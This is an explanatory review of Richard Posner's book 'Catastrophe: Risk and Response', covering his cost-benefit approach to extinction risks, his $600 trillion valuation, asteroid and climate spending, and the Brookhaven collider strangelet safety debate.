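# Richard Posner's "Catastrophe: Risk and Response" and the cost-benefit analysis of human extinction

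## What does Posner's book argue, and which catastrophes does it cover?

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner argued that governments spend too little on dangers that could end civilisation or the human species, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can help show where they should do more. Posner used "catastrophic risk" to mean a danger that will probably never materialise but would do almost unimaginable harm if it did. Rosen noted in *Risky Business* (2004) that the book was inspired by Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*, which imagines human extinction in a near future of bioterrorism and uncontrolled technology.

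Posner joined the University of Chicago Law School in 1969 and became one of the founders of law and economics, the field that applies economic theory to law. His *Economic Analysis of Law* (1973) was the field's seminal casebook. President Reagan appointed him to the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit in 1981, and he wrote about 3,300 opinions there before retiring in 2017. He died on 10 November 2026, aged 87 (University of Chicago Law School, 2026).

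The book ranges widely and digresses often. Edward Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a long review for economists, reduced its argument to four claims:

1. The risks are likely enough to deserve serious examination, and some are becoming likelier.
2. They get less attention than their severity warrants, partly for psychological, cultural and social reasons.
3. A simple framework based on cost-benefit analysis can handle them, even where the probabilities and consequences are wide bounds or barely informed guesses.
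4. Applying that framework suggests that society should do substantially more to avert them.

The third claim is the unusual one. Other writers had already warned of extinction, and some had estimated its probability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) lists John Leslie, who gave humanity a 30 percent chance of failing to survive the next five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who thought the odds of surviving the twenty-first century were no better than even. Posner called the risk "significant" without giving an overall number, but he added a way to judge whether present spending on each danger makes sense.

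Posner thought cost-benefit analysis was an indispensable step towards a decision, but he did not want the decision to rest on it alone. Most effective responses would be very expensive, he argued, and no sane government would buy an asteroid defence without some idea of its price and likely benefit. He had little patience with the precautionary principle, the maxim that it is better to be safe than sorry. He argued that its milder versions amount to cost-benefit analysis by someone who dislikes risk and so gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

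### The economic tools

Cost-benefit analysis compares the costs and benefits of a decision in money. It counts a harm that may never happen as an expected loss, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a town faces a 1-in-100 chance each year of a flood that would do $50 million of damage. Its expected loss is $500,000 a year. A flood wall that halves the chance of a flood saves the town $250,000 a year on average, so it is worth building if it costs less than that per year.

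The yearly cost of a precaution has to be compared with the yearly expected loss. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, illustrated this with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Sirens and better emergency services would probably have cost less than the average losses from tsunamis. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but outside the most exposed or least valuable areas, the yearly cost would probably exceed the yearly expected loss, even though the total loss when a tsunami strikes can be terrible.

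When the harm is death, the analyst has to put a price on it. Asking people what they would accept to die at once doesn't help, because most would refuse any sum, but they don't treat their lives as infinitely valuable either, or they would never drive. Economists therefore look at what people accept or pay for small changes in risk. Michael Stone gives an example in *Anti-Prognostication* (2005), a law-review note on the book. If a person demands $7,000 to bear a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, the value of a statistical life is $7,000 divided by 1/1,000, or $7 million. The estimates Posner cited ran from $4 million to $9 million, with $7 million as the central figure. Stone also recorded an objection from the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, that such studies measure how much people mind an added risk and not how much they value their lives. Defenders of the measure can concede this because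 most safety policy deals with added risk, but the objection matters more when the policy concerns everyone dying together.

The last tool is present value, which is what a future cost or benefit is worth today after discounting at a yearly rate. At 3 percent a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $74 now, and $100 due in a century about $5. Few people object to discounting money, but discounting lives has disturbing implications. Posner quoted the philosopher Derek Parfit's observation that at 5 percent, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. Protection against catastrophe costs money now, while its benefits, if any, are spread over a very long time, so the choice of rate can determine whether it seems worthwhile regardless of the scientific evidence. Posner conceded that it is unclear how much the living should care about their remote descendants.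 He nonetheless used these tools to value the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion.

### Four classes of catastrophe

Posner sorted catastrophes into four classes by cause: natural events, scientific accidents, unintended by-products of ordinary productive activity, and deliberate attacks. He analyzed one case from each class in full.

Posner's natural catastrophe is an asteroid impact, the only one of his four risks whose odds anyone can estimate objectively, by tracking objects in space and studying old impacts on the Earth and Moon. In Parson's summary, a body 10 kilometres across strikes every 50 to 100 million years and would kill most or all people through fire, shock waves, tsunamis and several years of blocked sunlight. A body one or two kilometres across strikes every 100,000 to one million years and could destroy an area the size of France. Asteroids of all sizes cause an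 expected 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year. Nearly all of that average comes from the largest and rarest impacts, so governments can learn little about the risk from annual death tolls, which are zero in almost every year.

The scientific accident would begin in a particle accelerator, where physicists smash heavy atomic nuclei together. The debris can include particles called strange quarks. A lump of matter containing them, called a strangelet, might in theory be stable and negatively charged. It would then attract the positively charged nuclei around it, fuse with them, convert some of their matter and grow. If it stayed stable and negative as it grew, the reaction would stop only when it ran out of nearby matter, and the Earth would be reduced to a sphere about 100 metres across. Physicists think each of those conditions is highly unlikely. The worry was about a collider at Brookhaven National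 Laboratory on Long Island, which started up in 2000.

Posner uses climate change as his example of a catastrophe caused by the by-products of ordinary activity, but he includes only abrupt change. The standard projection at the time was 1.4 to 5.8°C of warming by 2100, and Posner judged harm on that scale too small to justify the cost of preventing it. Parson found this hard to accept, since the top of the range is about as large as the difference between an ice age and today. Posner worried about a sudden shift: the loss of an ice sheet, which would raise the sea by five metres or more; a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation that keeps western Europe mild; a runaway release of stored greenhouse gases; or even a "snowball Earth" of frozen oceans. He gave no probability for any of these, and no official assessment had done so either.

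Posner chose bioterrorism as his example of a deliberate catastrophe. Natural selection tends to limit how deadly germs become, because a germ that kills its hosts too quickly has fewer chances to spread, but genetic engineers don't face that limit. A modified smallpox or Ebola virus with a high death rate, a long infectious incubation period, efficient spread through the air and no vaccine or treatment could in principle kill nearly everyone. Parson noted that it was not publicly known how hard such a weapon is to make, though about ten countries had or were suspected of having bioweapons programmes and dozens had suitable laboratories.

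Posner left out natural pandemics mainly because of the same point about natural selection, but also because of modern medicine and the fact that humanity survived the Black Death and the influenza of 1918. He opens his first chapter, *What are the catastrophic risks, and how catastrophic are they?*, with the 1918 influenza as "a reminder that nature may yet do us in" and allows that a deadlier strain could appear. But he considered pandemics too small for his purpose, as he did earthquakes, volcanoes and the loss of biodiversity. He excluded comets as too improbable, since only about 1 percent as many comets as asteroids come dangerously close, and he held that threats below some cutoff should get no attention because attention is also scarce. (Stone pointed to astronomers who suspect a large population of comets too dark for existing searches to detect, which would undo that argument.)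 Posner left out genetically modified crops and animals because their benefits are large and the feared takeover of wild species is unlikely.

Stone could not see why an event that killed "only" a quarter of humanity should count as less than catastrophic. Posner did not stick to his own threshold. His most persuasive asteroid calculation concerns an impact that kills 1.5 billion people, then a quarter of the world's population. He modelled abrupt climate change as a permanent 20 percent loss of output, and Parson wondered how a case with such modest losses had passed the screening. The four cases are better read as well-chosen examples than as the product of a consistent test.

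### Superintelligent machines and "gray goo"

Much has since been written about two of the dangers that Posner described and then put aside. The book's most quoted sentence on artificial intelligence, which Rosen reproduced, concerns "superintelligent robots" that might exterminate people, keep them in zoos or enslave them, with mind control to rule out a revolt, as in the film *The Matrix*. According to Stone, the surrounding argument takes up only a page or two. Posner argued that intelligent robots might outcompete people just as genetically modified salmon might outcompete wild ones. He then turned to chess, where IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He wrote that chess is modelled on war and that robots "several generations from now may be able to beat any nation" in a war. He granted that the comparison is loose, since a chess player has a limited number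 of moves and no resources to run out of. Stone added that chess players, unlike generals, can see the whole board.

Posner offered the reassurance that software, not hardware, was the obstacle to building a machine as capable as a human brain. Stone thought Posner overestimated this obstacle, and cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected computers that could reason by 2030 or 2040. Posner's and Moravec's timelines were closer than this suggests. Parson reports that Posner dismissed superintelligent machines because they would need decades of scientific advance, and in 2004 Moravec's dates were also decades away.

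Posner treated nanotechnology similarly. He distinguished self-assembly, in which simple parts combine into a somewhat more complex structure, from self-replication, in which a complex system copies itself. Self-assembly makes molecular manufacturing affordable and seems safe enough. But a self-replicating machine that escaped could multiply exponentially until it had consumed all living material and left "gray goo". Posner set this risk aside because the technology was far off, which left time to learn about it, and because nanotechnologists had already issued guidelines that would restrict such machines to power sources not found in nature.

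Readers disagreed about how seriously Posner took these dangers. *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006), a hostile libertarian review in Mises Daily, presented him as believing that people should be seriously concerned about both, and the publisher's blurb, as reproduced by Labyrinth Books, lists robot conquest among the possible extinction events that "warrant serious thought". Parson and Stone describe him as dismissing or playing down the same dangers. The text supports a position in between. Posner considered both dangers possible, but he did not estimate a probability or cost for either, or include them among the four risks he analysed. The investor and blogger Peter (2005), in an early review titled *Catastrophe*, admired the book's survey of dangers but was disappointed that it gave AI so little attention.

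Waiting was consistent with Posner's general outlook. In his fourth chapter, *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, he called it "a source of modest comfort" that the danger grows with science and technology, since the worst of it is some decades away and there is time to prepare. He immediately added, "But we must begin." For AI, the book offers only its general proposals for more scientific training among lawyers and a specialist science court, which Stone discusses under that heading.

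### Why people neglect these risks

Posner thought these risks were serious, and he attributed the lack of interest in them partly to ignorance of science. He cited surveys in which only a third of American adults knew what a molecule is, 39 percent believed astrology was scientific, and little more than half knew that the Earth takes a year to go round the Sun. He suggested that many Americans may value science merely as another kind of magic. People who have prospered from technology without understanding it tend to overestimate its benefits and underestimate its costs.

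Posner thought experts had contributed to public neglect of catastrophic risks. "After enough false prophecies of doom, people stop paying attention," he wrote. His example was the astronomer Carl Sagan, who said on television in January 1991 that oil fires in the Gulf War would have effects much like those of the 1815 Tambora eruption, which ruined harvests across North America and western Europe. No such disaster followed.

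Posner also puts some of the blame on fiction, though reviewers describe his argument differently. According to WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005), the page for a radio interview with Posner, he thinks science fiction lulls its audience because the disasters in it often fail to happen. Mises Daily gives a similar version, in which people dismiss the real dangers as "the stuff of science fiction". Stone read the same pages as a complaint that films such as *Armageddon* and *Outbreak* exaggerate the risks. Both could be true, since an audience could picture an asteroid strike vividly and still think it absurd.

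*Thinking about the indeterminate* (2005), by the risk psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, draws out the psychological core of the explanation, which is that people can easily imagine these events but cannot grasp their probabilities, especially for something that has never happened and so has no record from which to estimate a frequency. Incentives make matters worse, since a country that pays for an asteroid defence protects every other country for free. Posner thought this obstacle smaller than it sounds, because a defence might cost only a few billion dollars over several years, which the United States could afford alone.

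Stone noticed that these explanations are hard to reconcile with Posner's earlier work. Posner had been a critic of behavioural economics, which uses psychology to show where people depart from the rational choices that standard economic theory assumes. He had once written that rats are at least as rational as human beings, if rationality means achieving one's ends at least cost. In *Catastrophe* he relied on psychology to explain why people misjudge risk, and he offered cost-benefit analysis partly as a corrective. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had drawn on behavioural economics to make a similar case for cost-benefit analysis. Stone concluded that Posner had at least partly adopted the approach he used to resist.

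Posner denied that such errors show people to be irrational, "only that human mental capacity is limited", so people need shortcuts to direct their attention. A traditional economist can accept this by treating attention as a scarce resource. Fischhoff welcomed Posner's restraint but was uneasy about the evidence. He found that Posner's conclusions about human judgment often did not match his own reading of the research, and that Posner seemed to give sources of very different quality the same weight.

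## How does Posner put a price on human extinction?

Posner estimated the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion. He doubled the world population at the time, 6 billion, to account for the people who would never be born, and valued each of the 12 billion lives at $50,000.

Posner meant the figure to be low, and called it "extremely conservative" in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). According to Mises Daily, trying to price extinction at all reduced his whole approach to absurdity. An economist would instead be surprised by the price per life, because the US Environmental Protection Agency was using about $6.1 million, more than a hundred times as much, when Sunstein wrote *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*.

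### Why only $50,000 a life?

Posner accepted the standard studies, which value a statistical life in rich countries at a few million dollars. But he proposed cutting that value about a hundredfold when the probability of death is below one in a million. Parson thought this the strangest proposal in the book. People pay less to avoid a smaller risk, but on the standard view the payment falls in proportion to the risk, so the value of a life stays the same. Posner's proposal would reduce the payment about a hundredfold further.

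Removing a 2-in-a-million risk of death is worth $10 to a person if a life is valued at $5 million. Removing a 0.5-in-a-million risk is worth 2.5 cents if a life is valued at $50,000. The second risk is a quarter of the first, but removing it is worth only 1/400 as much. Someone facing four of these smaller risks would pay a total of 10 cents to remove them one at a time, but $10 to remove all four together.

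Posner gave three reasons for the cut, and Parson rejected all of them. One was that the studies don't cover such small risks. Most look at chances of death between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Parson replied that researchers could hardly study much smaller risks, because even at $5 million a life the sums would be a few dollars or less. In any case, a lack of evidence about tiny risks is no reason to think the value of life falls.

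Posner also cited psychological research in which people ignore very small risks. A few paragraphs later, he acknowledged that the same research finds people overestimate small risks that are unknown, uncontrollable or dreaded. Several of his catastrophes fit that description.

Posner's remaining reason was an analogy with large risks. The money people demand per unit of risk rises steeply as a risk grows large, and he suggested that the rate might also change when the risk is tiny. Parson answered that consistent models of choice produce the steep rise, but also give a constant value of life for every risk below about 1 in 1,000.

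The reduced value does limited damage to the book's conclusions. Posner used it only for his two least likely disasters, a 10-kilometre asteroid and the collider accident, where he wanted a lower bound on the loss. The usual value would strengthen the case for protection.

### Working backwards from spending

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis needs a probability, and for most of these risks Posner didn't have one he trusted. He instead divided the money spent against a risk by the loss it threatens, which gives the probability at which spending equals expected loss. He called this inverse cost-benefit analysis and compared it to inferring probabilities from insurance premiums. An insurer that charges $1,000 a year to cover a $100,000 house against fire presumably puts the chance of a fire at no more than about 1 percent. Similarly, a government that spends $1 billion a year to avert a $100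 billion disaster is acting as if the yearly probability were 1 percent. If independent estimates are much higher, it may be spending too little.

The table gives the results for three of Posner's risks, with the arithmetic corrected. The last column gives the estimates Parson compared with Posner's. For bioterrorism and climate, these are largely Parson's own judgment.

| Catastrophe | Loss | Yearly spending | Implied yearly probability | Estimated yearly probability |
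|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-kilometre asteroid | $600 trillion | $4 million | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 2-kilometre asteroid | $3 quadrillion | $4 million | 1 in 750 million | 1 in 250,000 |
| Bioterrorist attack on the US | $1 quadrillion | $2 billion | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Abrupt climate change (US losses) | $67 trillion | $1.7 billion | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 100,000 to several in 10,000 |

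The $4 million was NASA's yearly spending on mapping large asteroids, out of a budget of more than $10 billion. That looks about right for the risk of extinction. (Parson rounds the implied probability to 1 in 100 million, which is even closer to the estimated one.) Because the smaller asteroid's probability is above one in a million, Posner valued the 1.5 billion deaths it would cause at $2 million each, a worldwide average. He did not double the deaths, since humanity would survive. The implied probability is then about 3,000 times lower than the estimated one, and Posner concluded that the government should spend more.

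The reduced value of life also causes a problem when comparing the two asteroids, because one that kills a quarter of humanity comes out five times as costly as one that kills everybody.

For bioterrorism, Posner imagined an attack that killed 100 million Americans. At $7 million each, the deaths cost $700 trillion, and he raised the total to $1 quadrillion to cover other harm. He used the full $7 million because he saw no convincing reason to think the probability of such an attack was below 1 in 100,000. But that assumption already implies that too little is being spent, since 1 in 100,000 is five times the probability implied by the spending. The method is supposed to help when the probability is unknown, yet Posner needed a rough probability to choose the value of a life.

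The spending figure is also open to dispute. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, a report on a talk he gave in 2005, objected that he had counted only direct spending on biodefence. It argued for including intelligence and military operations against terrorists, along with the benefits of medical biotechnology and better communications, and guessed that the implied probability would then be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Probabilities in that range would require the equivalent of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year in spending. But Posner pointed out that the $2 billion also protects against smaller attacks, so only part of it should be counted as protection against the largest one. That would lower the implied probability.

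In the climate calculation, the permanent 20 percent loss of output comes to $2 trillion a year for an economy of about $10 trillion, roughly the size Posner's figures imply for the United States. Dividing by a discount rate of 3 percent gives a present value of about $67 trillion. Posner then made an arithmetic error, so the book gives the implied probability as 1 in 388,000, which is ten times too low. Reason reported that he repeated the figure in his talk. Parson, who found the mistake, also added about $3 billion a year of spending on energy technology that Posner had left out, and assumed the catastrophe was a few decades away. The correction and these changes raised the implied probability to about 1 in 10,000 a year, in the middle of the plausible range. On those numbers, spending might have been about right, or as much as ten times too low.

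Posner's reason for ignoring gradual warming was weaker. He cited an estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that warming of 2.4°C by 2105 would cost $4 trillion in present value. He treated the whole sum as the cost of gradual change and judged it negligible. But roughly half of it was what people would pay to avoid a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, which he was trying to separate from gradual change.

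### Total spending and the next dollar

Posner's method descends from a well-known rule in negligence law. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that people who cause an injury should be liable if the precaution they failed to take would have cost less than the probability of the injury multiplied by its size. Posner showed in 1972 how to make economic sense of this rule. If courts apply it to each additional precaution, people will keep adding precautions until the next one would cost more than it saves, which is the best result for society. Hand never made clear whether he meant the next precaution or all of them together. Parson's main technical objection is that *Catastrophe* compares total costs and benefits instead of those of each additional precaution.

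Posner acknowledged the problem in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, where he called the result of the inverse method "just a clue" and gave an example of how it can mislead. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and has a 10 percent chance of happening, so the expected loss is $10 billion. If the government spends $1 billion and this cuts the expected loss to $500 million, spending a second billion to remove the rest would be a waste, even though $1 billion looks like far too little next to the original $10 billion.

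Parson worked out when the comparison of totals gives the right answer. Suppose that spending E a year leaves a yearly probability of disaster

P = kE^(−a),

where k is a constant and a is the elasticity of risk, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Society wants to make the sum of its spending and its expected loss, E + PL, as small as possible. Raising spending by 1 percent costs 0.01E and reduces the expected loss by about 0.01aPL. At the best level of spending these two amounts are equal, so

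E = aPL.

Posner's rule omits *a*, so it is correct only if *a* equals 1, which means that a 1 percent increase in spending always cuts the risk by 1 percent. If *a* is 0.1, the government should spend only a tenth of the expected loss. If nothing can reduce the risk, it should spend nothing, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

The formula also shows why a very large gap between spending and expected loss is still informative. On Posner's figures, the expected loss from a 2-kilometre asteroid is $12 billion a year. Spending $4 million would be optimal only if the elasticity, a, were about 0.0003, which would mean that doubling the budget reduced the risk by about 0.02 percent. It is hard to believe that a few more telescopes would achieve so little, at least if somebody also develops a way to deflect the asteroids they find. For climate change the gap is at most about tenfold, and an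 elasticity of 0.1 would be enough to account for it. Parson was willing to tolerate the method for rough comparisons between numbers that are far apart, a condition the 2-kilometre asteroid meets much better than climate change does.

Parson also complained that Posner gave each risk a single probability without asking how much existing precautions had reduced it. When Parson checked in May 2006, astronomers had catalogued 159 of the estimated 200 to 250 asteroids at least a kilometre across that pass close to Earth's orbit. Each one they find to be on a safe course leaves fewer that could arrive without warning. The figure of 1 in 250,000 comes from the long-run rate of impacts, so it overstates the danger that remains after a successful search.

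Even if a government could reliably establish that it spends too little, it would still have to decide what to buy. For asteroids the choice is fairly simple. Posner supported two existing proposals for new telescopes, and Parson added that somebody would have to develop a way to deflect asteroids, which nobody was then working on. Spending more to prevent bioterrorism could even increase the risk, because, as Posner noted, every extra scientist or guard with access to deadly germs is another person who could misuse them. The main remedies for bioterrorism are limits on research and civil liberties, and the $2 billion does not include their costs. Posner's main remedy for climate change was a tax on emissions, and most of its cost would fall outside the government's budget.

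Building an asteroid defence in one year would cost much more than building it over ten, because a crash programme would have to pull workers and equipment away from other projects. Posner thought this was a reason to limit spending in the short run, even on a serious risk.

To choose between actual policies, Posner had to go back to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In an example from the 2008 chapter, there is a 70 percent chance that warming will cause a $1 trillion loss in 2024, and everyone will learn in 2014 whether it is coming. Emission controls costing $500 billion would prevent the loss even if the government waited until 2014 to impose them. Waiting is therefore better than imposing them at once, since there is a 30 percent chance that they won't be needed. Modest controls costing $100 billion today would be better still, because they would speed up new technology and halve the later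 bill to $250 billion.

Posner got the discounting wrong here too. At his 3 percent rate, $500 billion due in ten years is worth about $372 billion today, not the $425 billion he gave. With the correct figure, waiting has an expected cost of about $260 billion, and the modest controls reduce that by $130 billion and cost $100 billion, so his conclusion still holds. But it depends on knowing how much the early controls would reduce later costs, and the inverse method leaves out that sort of information.

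### Discounting and future generations

Parson thought Posner had correctly identified the trade-off between present and future as the deepest problem in climate policy but then avoided it. Posner sketches a few alternatives to conventional discounting but never uses them in his calculations.

The 2008 chapter explains one of them, the "time horizons" approach. At a discount rate r, a loss of $1 a year forever has a present value of $1/r. At 4 percent that is $25, the same as counting the next 25 years in full and ignoring everything afterwards. At 1 percent it is $100, or a century counted in full. Choosing a discount rate therefore means deciding whose welfare matters. A rate of 4 percent suits people who care about the next generation as much as their own but not about later ones, and 1 percent suits those who care equally about everyone living this century. Posner leaned towards the lower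 rate but thought even this might be too high, because most people want some human civilisation to survive in later centuries. He wrote that "we are grateful that the Romans did not exterminate the human race" in their chagrin at the end of their empire.

The $600 trillion figure has an implicit time horizon, although Posner didn't present it that way. If the population stayed at 6 billion and people lived for 75 years, another 6 billion would be born over the next 75 years. Doubling the number of deaths therefore counts only about one lifetime's worth of births. Counting ten future populations of 6 billion would raise the total to $3.3 quadrillion, even at $50,000 a life.

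Posner also suggested adding up risks over a longer period. A yearly chance of 1 in 75 million that a 10-kilometre asteroid will strike becomes about 1 in 750,000 over a century. He thought this might be high enough to justify spending several hundred million dollars, or perhaps several billion. This conflicts with his reduced value of life, because 1 in 750,000 is above the one-in-a-million cutoff. An analyst would value each life threatened by the same asteroid at $50,000 if they measured the risk by the year, but at millions of dollars if they measured it by the century.

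Posner argued that abrupt climate change makes it unnecessary to choose a discount rate, since it could happen at any time and is therefore a present danger. But the rate still matters because he assumed that the damage, once begun, would last forever. The loss is $67 trillion at a rate of 3 percent and $200 trillion at 1 percent. He also observed that a catastrophe could leave later generations poorer than the present one. The usual argument for postponing costs is that people in the future will be richer, so he suggested that this might even justify a negative discount rate, which would make future losses count for more than present ones.

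### What the United States spends on asteroids now

American spending on asteroids has grown since Posner wrote. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requested $304.2 million for planetary defence, about 75 times the $4 million in his calculation, though the request covers more than mapping large asteroids. It included $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed to find dangerous asteroids. Congress gave the telescope $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. NASA (2026) was still building it in October 2026.

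The request left about $38 million for everything else in the planetary defence programme, including any work on deflection. In 2022, NASA showed that deflection is possible by hitting a small asteroid with its DART spacecraft and changing the asteroid's orbit.

Posner's method leads to contradictory conclusions about a budget of about $300 million. Compared with his estimated loss of $3 quadrillion from a 2-kilometre asteroid, that budget implies a probability of 1 in 10 million, so spending is about 40 times too low if the chance is 1 in 250,000. Compared with his $600 trillion estimate for extinction, the same budget implies a probability of 1 in 2 million, and spending is 25 to 50 times too high. The contradiction comes mostly from valuing a life at $50,000.

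The present level of spending is also temporary. Under NASA's 2025 plan, spending on planetary defence falls to about $80 million a year from 2028, once the agency has paid for most of the telescope. The White House's 2027 request would cut NASA's whole science budget by 46 percent, as Dreier (2026) reported in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, but Congress had not decided on the request by mid-November 2026.

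## How did Posner judge the Brookhaven collider, and who did he think should decide such cases?

Posner's figures implied that the Brookhaven collider was not worth running. He estimated a net gain of about $400 million before counting the small chance that it would destroy the Earth, which he valued as a cost of about $500 million. This result depends on a probability that no physicist had estimated, and using another figure from the same safety studies reverses it. Posner also distrusted how the laboratory had reached its decision, because the physicists who judged the collider safe came from the field whose researchers wanted to use it.

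### How a strangelet could destroy the Earth

Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, up and down. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that matter that also contains strange quarks might be more stable. Ordinary nuclei would not turn into it by themselves, because many of their quarks would have to change at the same time. The feared chain reaction would therefore need a strangelet to start it.

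Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to examine the danger. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999) set out four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, a collision between nuclei would have to be able to make such a lump, and the most stable form of strange matter would have to carry a negative charge.

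In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, theorists at the European physics laboratory CERN, explained how a negatively charged strangelet could keep growing. Each nucleus it absorbed might make it positive for a while, but it could capture electrons until it was negative again. At about 0.3 billionths of a gram it would be too heavy for solid matter to support and would sink to the centre of the Earth. At five times that mass it would be larger than an atom, and gravity and heat would keep bringing it nuclei whatever its charge. If the process ran away, the planet would explode like a supernova.

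### Why physicists dismissed it

A strangelet would probably have the wrong charge to cause a disaster. Up quarks have a charge of +2/3, while down and strange quarks have −1/3, so equal numbers of all three would be neutral. Strange quarks are heavier and take more energy to make, so strange matter should contain slightly fewer of them, which would make it positive. A positive strangelet would repel nuclei, attract electrons and behave like an unusual atom. Stronger forces between the quarks could make the charge negative, but they would also tend to pull the strangelet apart.

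A collider is also unlikely to make strangelets. Small strangelets should be unstable, for much the same reason that light nuclei are less stable than iron, and the collisions are far too hot. Busza and colleagues compared making one in a collider to making an ice cube in a furnace. Using a model designed to overstate the chances, they calculated that it would take about 10<sup>46</sup> collisions to make one negative strangelet with the mass of 20 protons. They expected about 200 billion collisions in ten years at Brookhaven, which puts the probability of making one in that time at about 2 in 10<sup>35</sup>.

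Physicists had also searched for strangelets for 15 years, in ordinary matter and in lower-energy collisions, and found none. Busza and colleagues acknowledged that those experiments had produced too few collisions to prove the new machine safe. They therefore used evidence from the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays, the fast nuclei that travel through space. Over five billion years, iron nuclei from space have hit iron on the lunar surface about 10<sup>28</sup> times with enough energy to be relevant. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets at any appreciable rate, the Moon would have become a strangelet itself.

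Dar and colleagues at CERN found a gap in this argument. When a cosmic ray strikes a stationary nucleus, the products keep moving at close to the speed of light, so a strangelet would probably break up against other nuclei before it could slow down and grow. At Brookhaven two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. Dar's team therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. If those collisions produced slow strangelets, the strangelets would drift into the gas that forms stars and later destroy the stars, and astronomers would see more supernovae than they do.

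This argument also has a loophole. A strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second, but far less time than the millions of years a star takes to form, could do harm at Brookhaven and still vanish harmlessly in space. Busza and colleagues considered both loopholes highly contrived, but conceded that together they left "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger, so their confidence ultimately rested on theory.

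### What the safety studies actually calculated

Both teams calculated upper bounds, meaning the largest risk consistent with the survival of the Moon or the stars. The table gives the bounds from the final Brookhaven assessment and the CERN paper, as the physicist Adrian Kent (2000) reported them in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. The last column shows each ten-year bound multiplied by a world population of 6 billion.

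| Evidence and assumption | Upper bound over ten years | Yearly equivalent | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron hitting iron, lower energy | 1 in 50 billion | 1 in 500 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon: gold hitting iron, lower energy | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5 million | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron hitting iron, Brookhaven's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 60,000 |
| Moon: gold hitting iron, Brookhaven's energy | No useful limit | – | – |
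| Stars: CERN team's main case | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 500 million | 120 |
| Stars: CERN team's most pessimistic case | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5 million | 12,000 |

Later writers disagree about these numbers. Parson gives the Brookhaven team's middle bound as 1 in 500,000 a year and says that an early draft had put it at 1 in 5 million. Kent, who had criticised the first version, says the team began with 1 in 500,000 and then tightened the bound to 1 in 5 million. The final assessment supports Kent. (Kent's paper is itself inconsistent about the weakest revised lunar bound, giving it as 2 in 100,000 in one place and 1 in 100,000 in another. The assessment has 1 in 100,000.) The physicist Joseph Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, reports that Posner took the figure of 1 in 5 million from the CERN team. The figure does follow from their paper,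 but only from the most pessimistic case.

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, so the true risk could be anywhere below it. Kent pointed out that if current theory is correct, the risk is exactly zero.

### Posner's calculation

Posner used a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million. Parson describes this as an interpolation between the two teams' results, and it is the simple average of 1 in 5 million and 1 in 500 million. The pessimistic figure accounts for 99 percent of that average.

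Posner valued the collider's benefits at $250 million a year for ten years. At a 3 percent discount rate, $1 a year for ten years is worth about $8.53 today, so the benefits are worth $2.13 billion. The costs had a present value of $1.7 billion, so without any risk of disaster the benefits exceed the costs by a little over $400 million. An annual 1-in-10-million chance of losing $600 trillion, his low figure for human extinction, is an expected loss of $60 million a year, or about $500 million in present value over the decade. With that loss included, the collider has a net cost of about $100 million.

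With the CERN team's main bound of 1 in 500 million, the expected loss falls to $1.2 million a year, or about $10 million in total, and the collider has a net benefit of about $400 million instead of a net loss. Costs and benefits are equal at a yearly probability of about 1 in 12 million, so the collider only narrowly fails the test at Posner's figure. The theoretical estimate of 2 in 10<sup>35</sup> would make the expected loss far less than a cent, though an estimate that small is only as reliable as the model behind it.

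Other changes affect the result just as much. Posner had valued each life at only $50,000, and Parson noted that a conventional value would raise the loss 40 to 100 times. Even at 1 in 500 million, the risk would then cost between $400 million and $1 billion, enough to cancel the gain or turn it into a large loss. Posner also admitted later in the book that he thought the collider's true benefits might be close to zero or negative. If they are below about $200 million a year, the collider fails the cost-benefit test even with no danger to the Earth, but if they are $1 billion, as Parson thought some people would claim, it passes easily at Posner's own probability.

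The calculation makes people say what they think the research is worth, but it can't settle the case when defensible values for any of three inputs change the answer. In 2005, The Harvard Crimson asked Harvard's experimental particle physicists whether Posner's figures were right, and they unanimously said no.

### How small a risk is small enough?

Kent's criticism of the safety studies doesn't depend on putting a price on lives. The CERN team's main bound on the risk over ten years is 2 in 100 million, which allows 120 expected deaths when multiplied by 6 billion people. Kent doubted that any government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public. Someone who dislikes risk should think this small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths, so the bound alone could not show that the experiment was acceptable. Álvaro De Rújula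 of the CERN team told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

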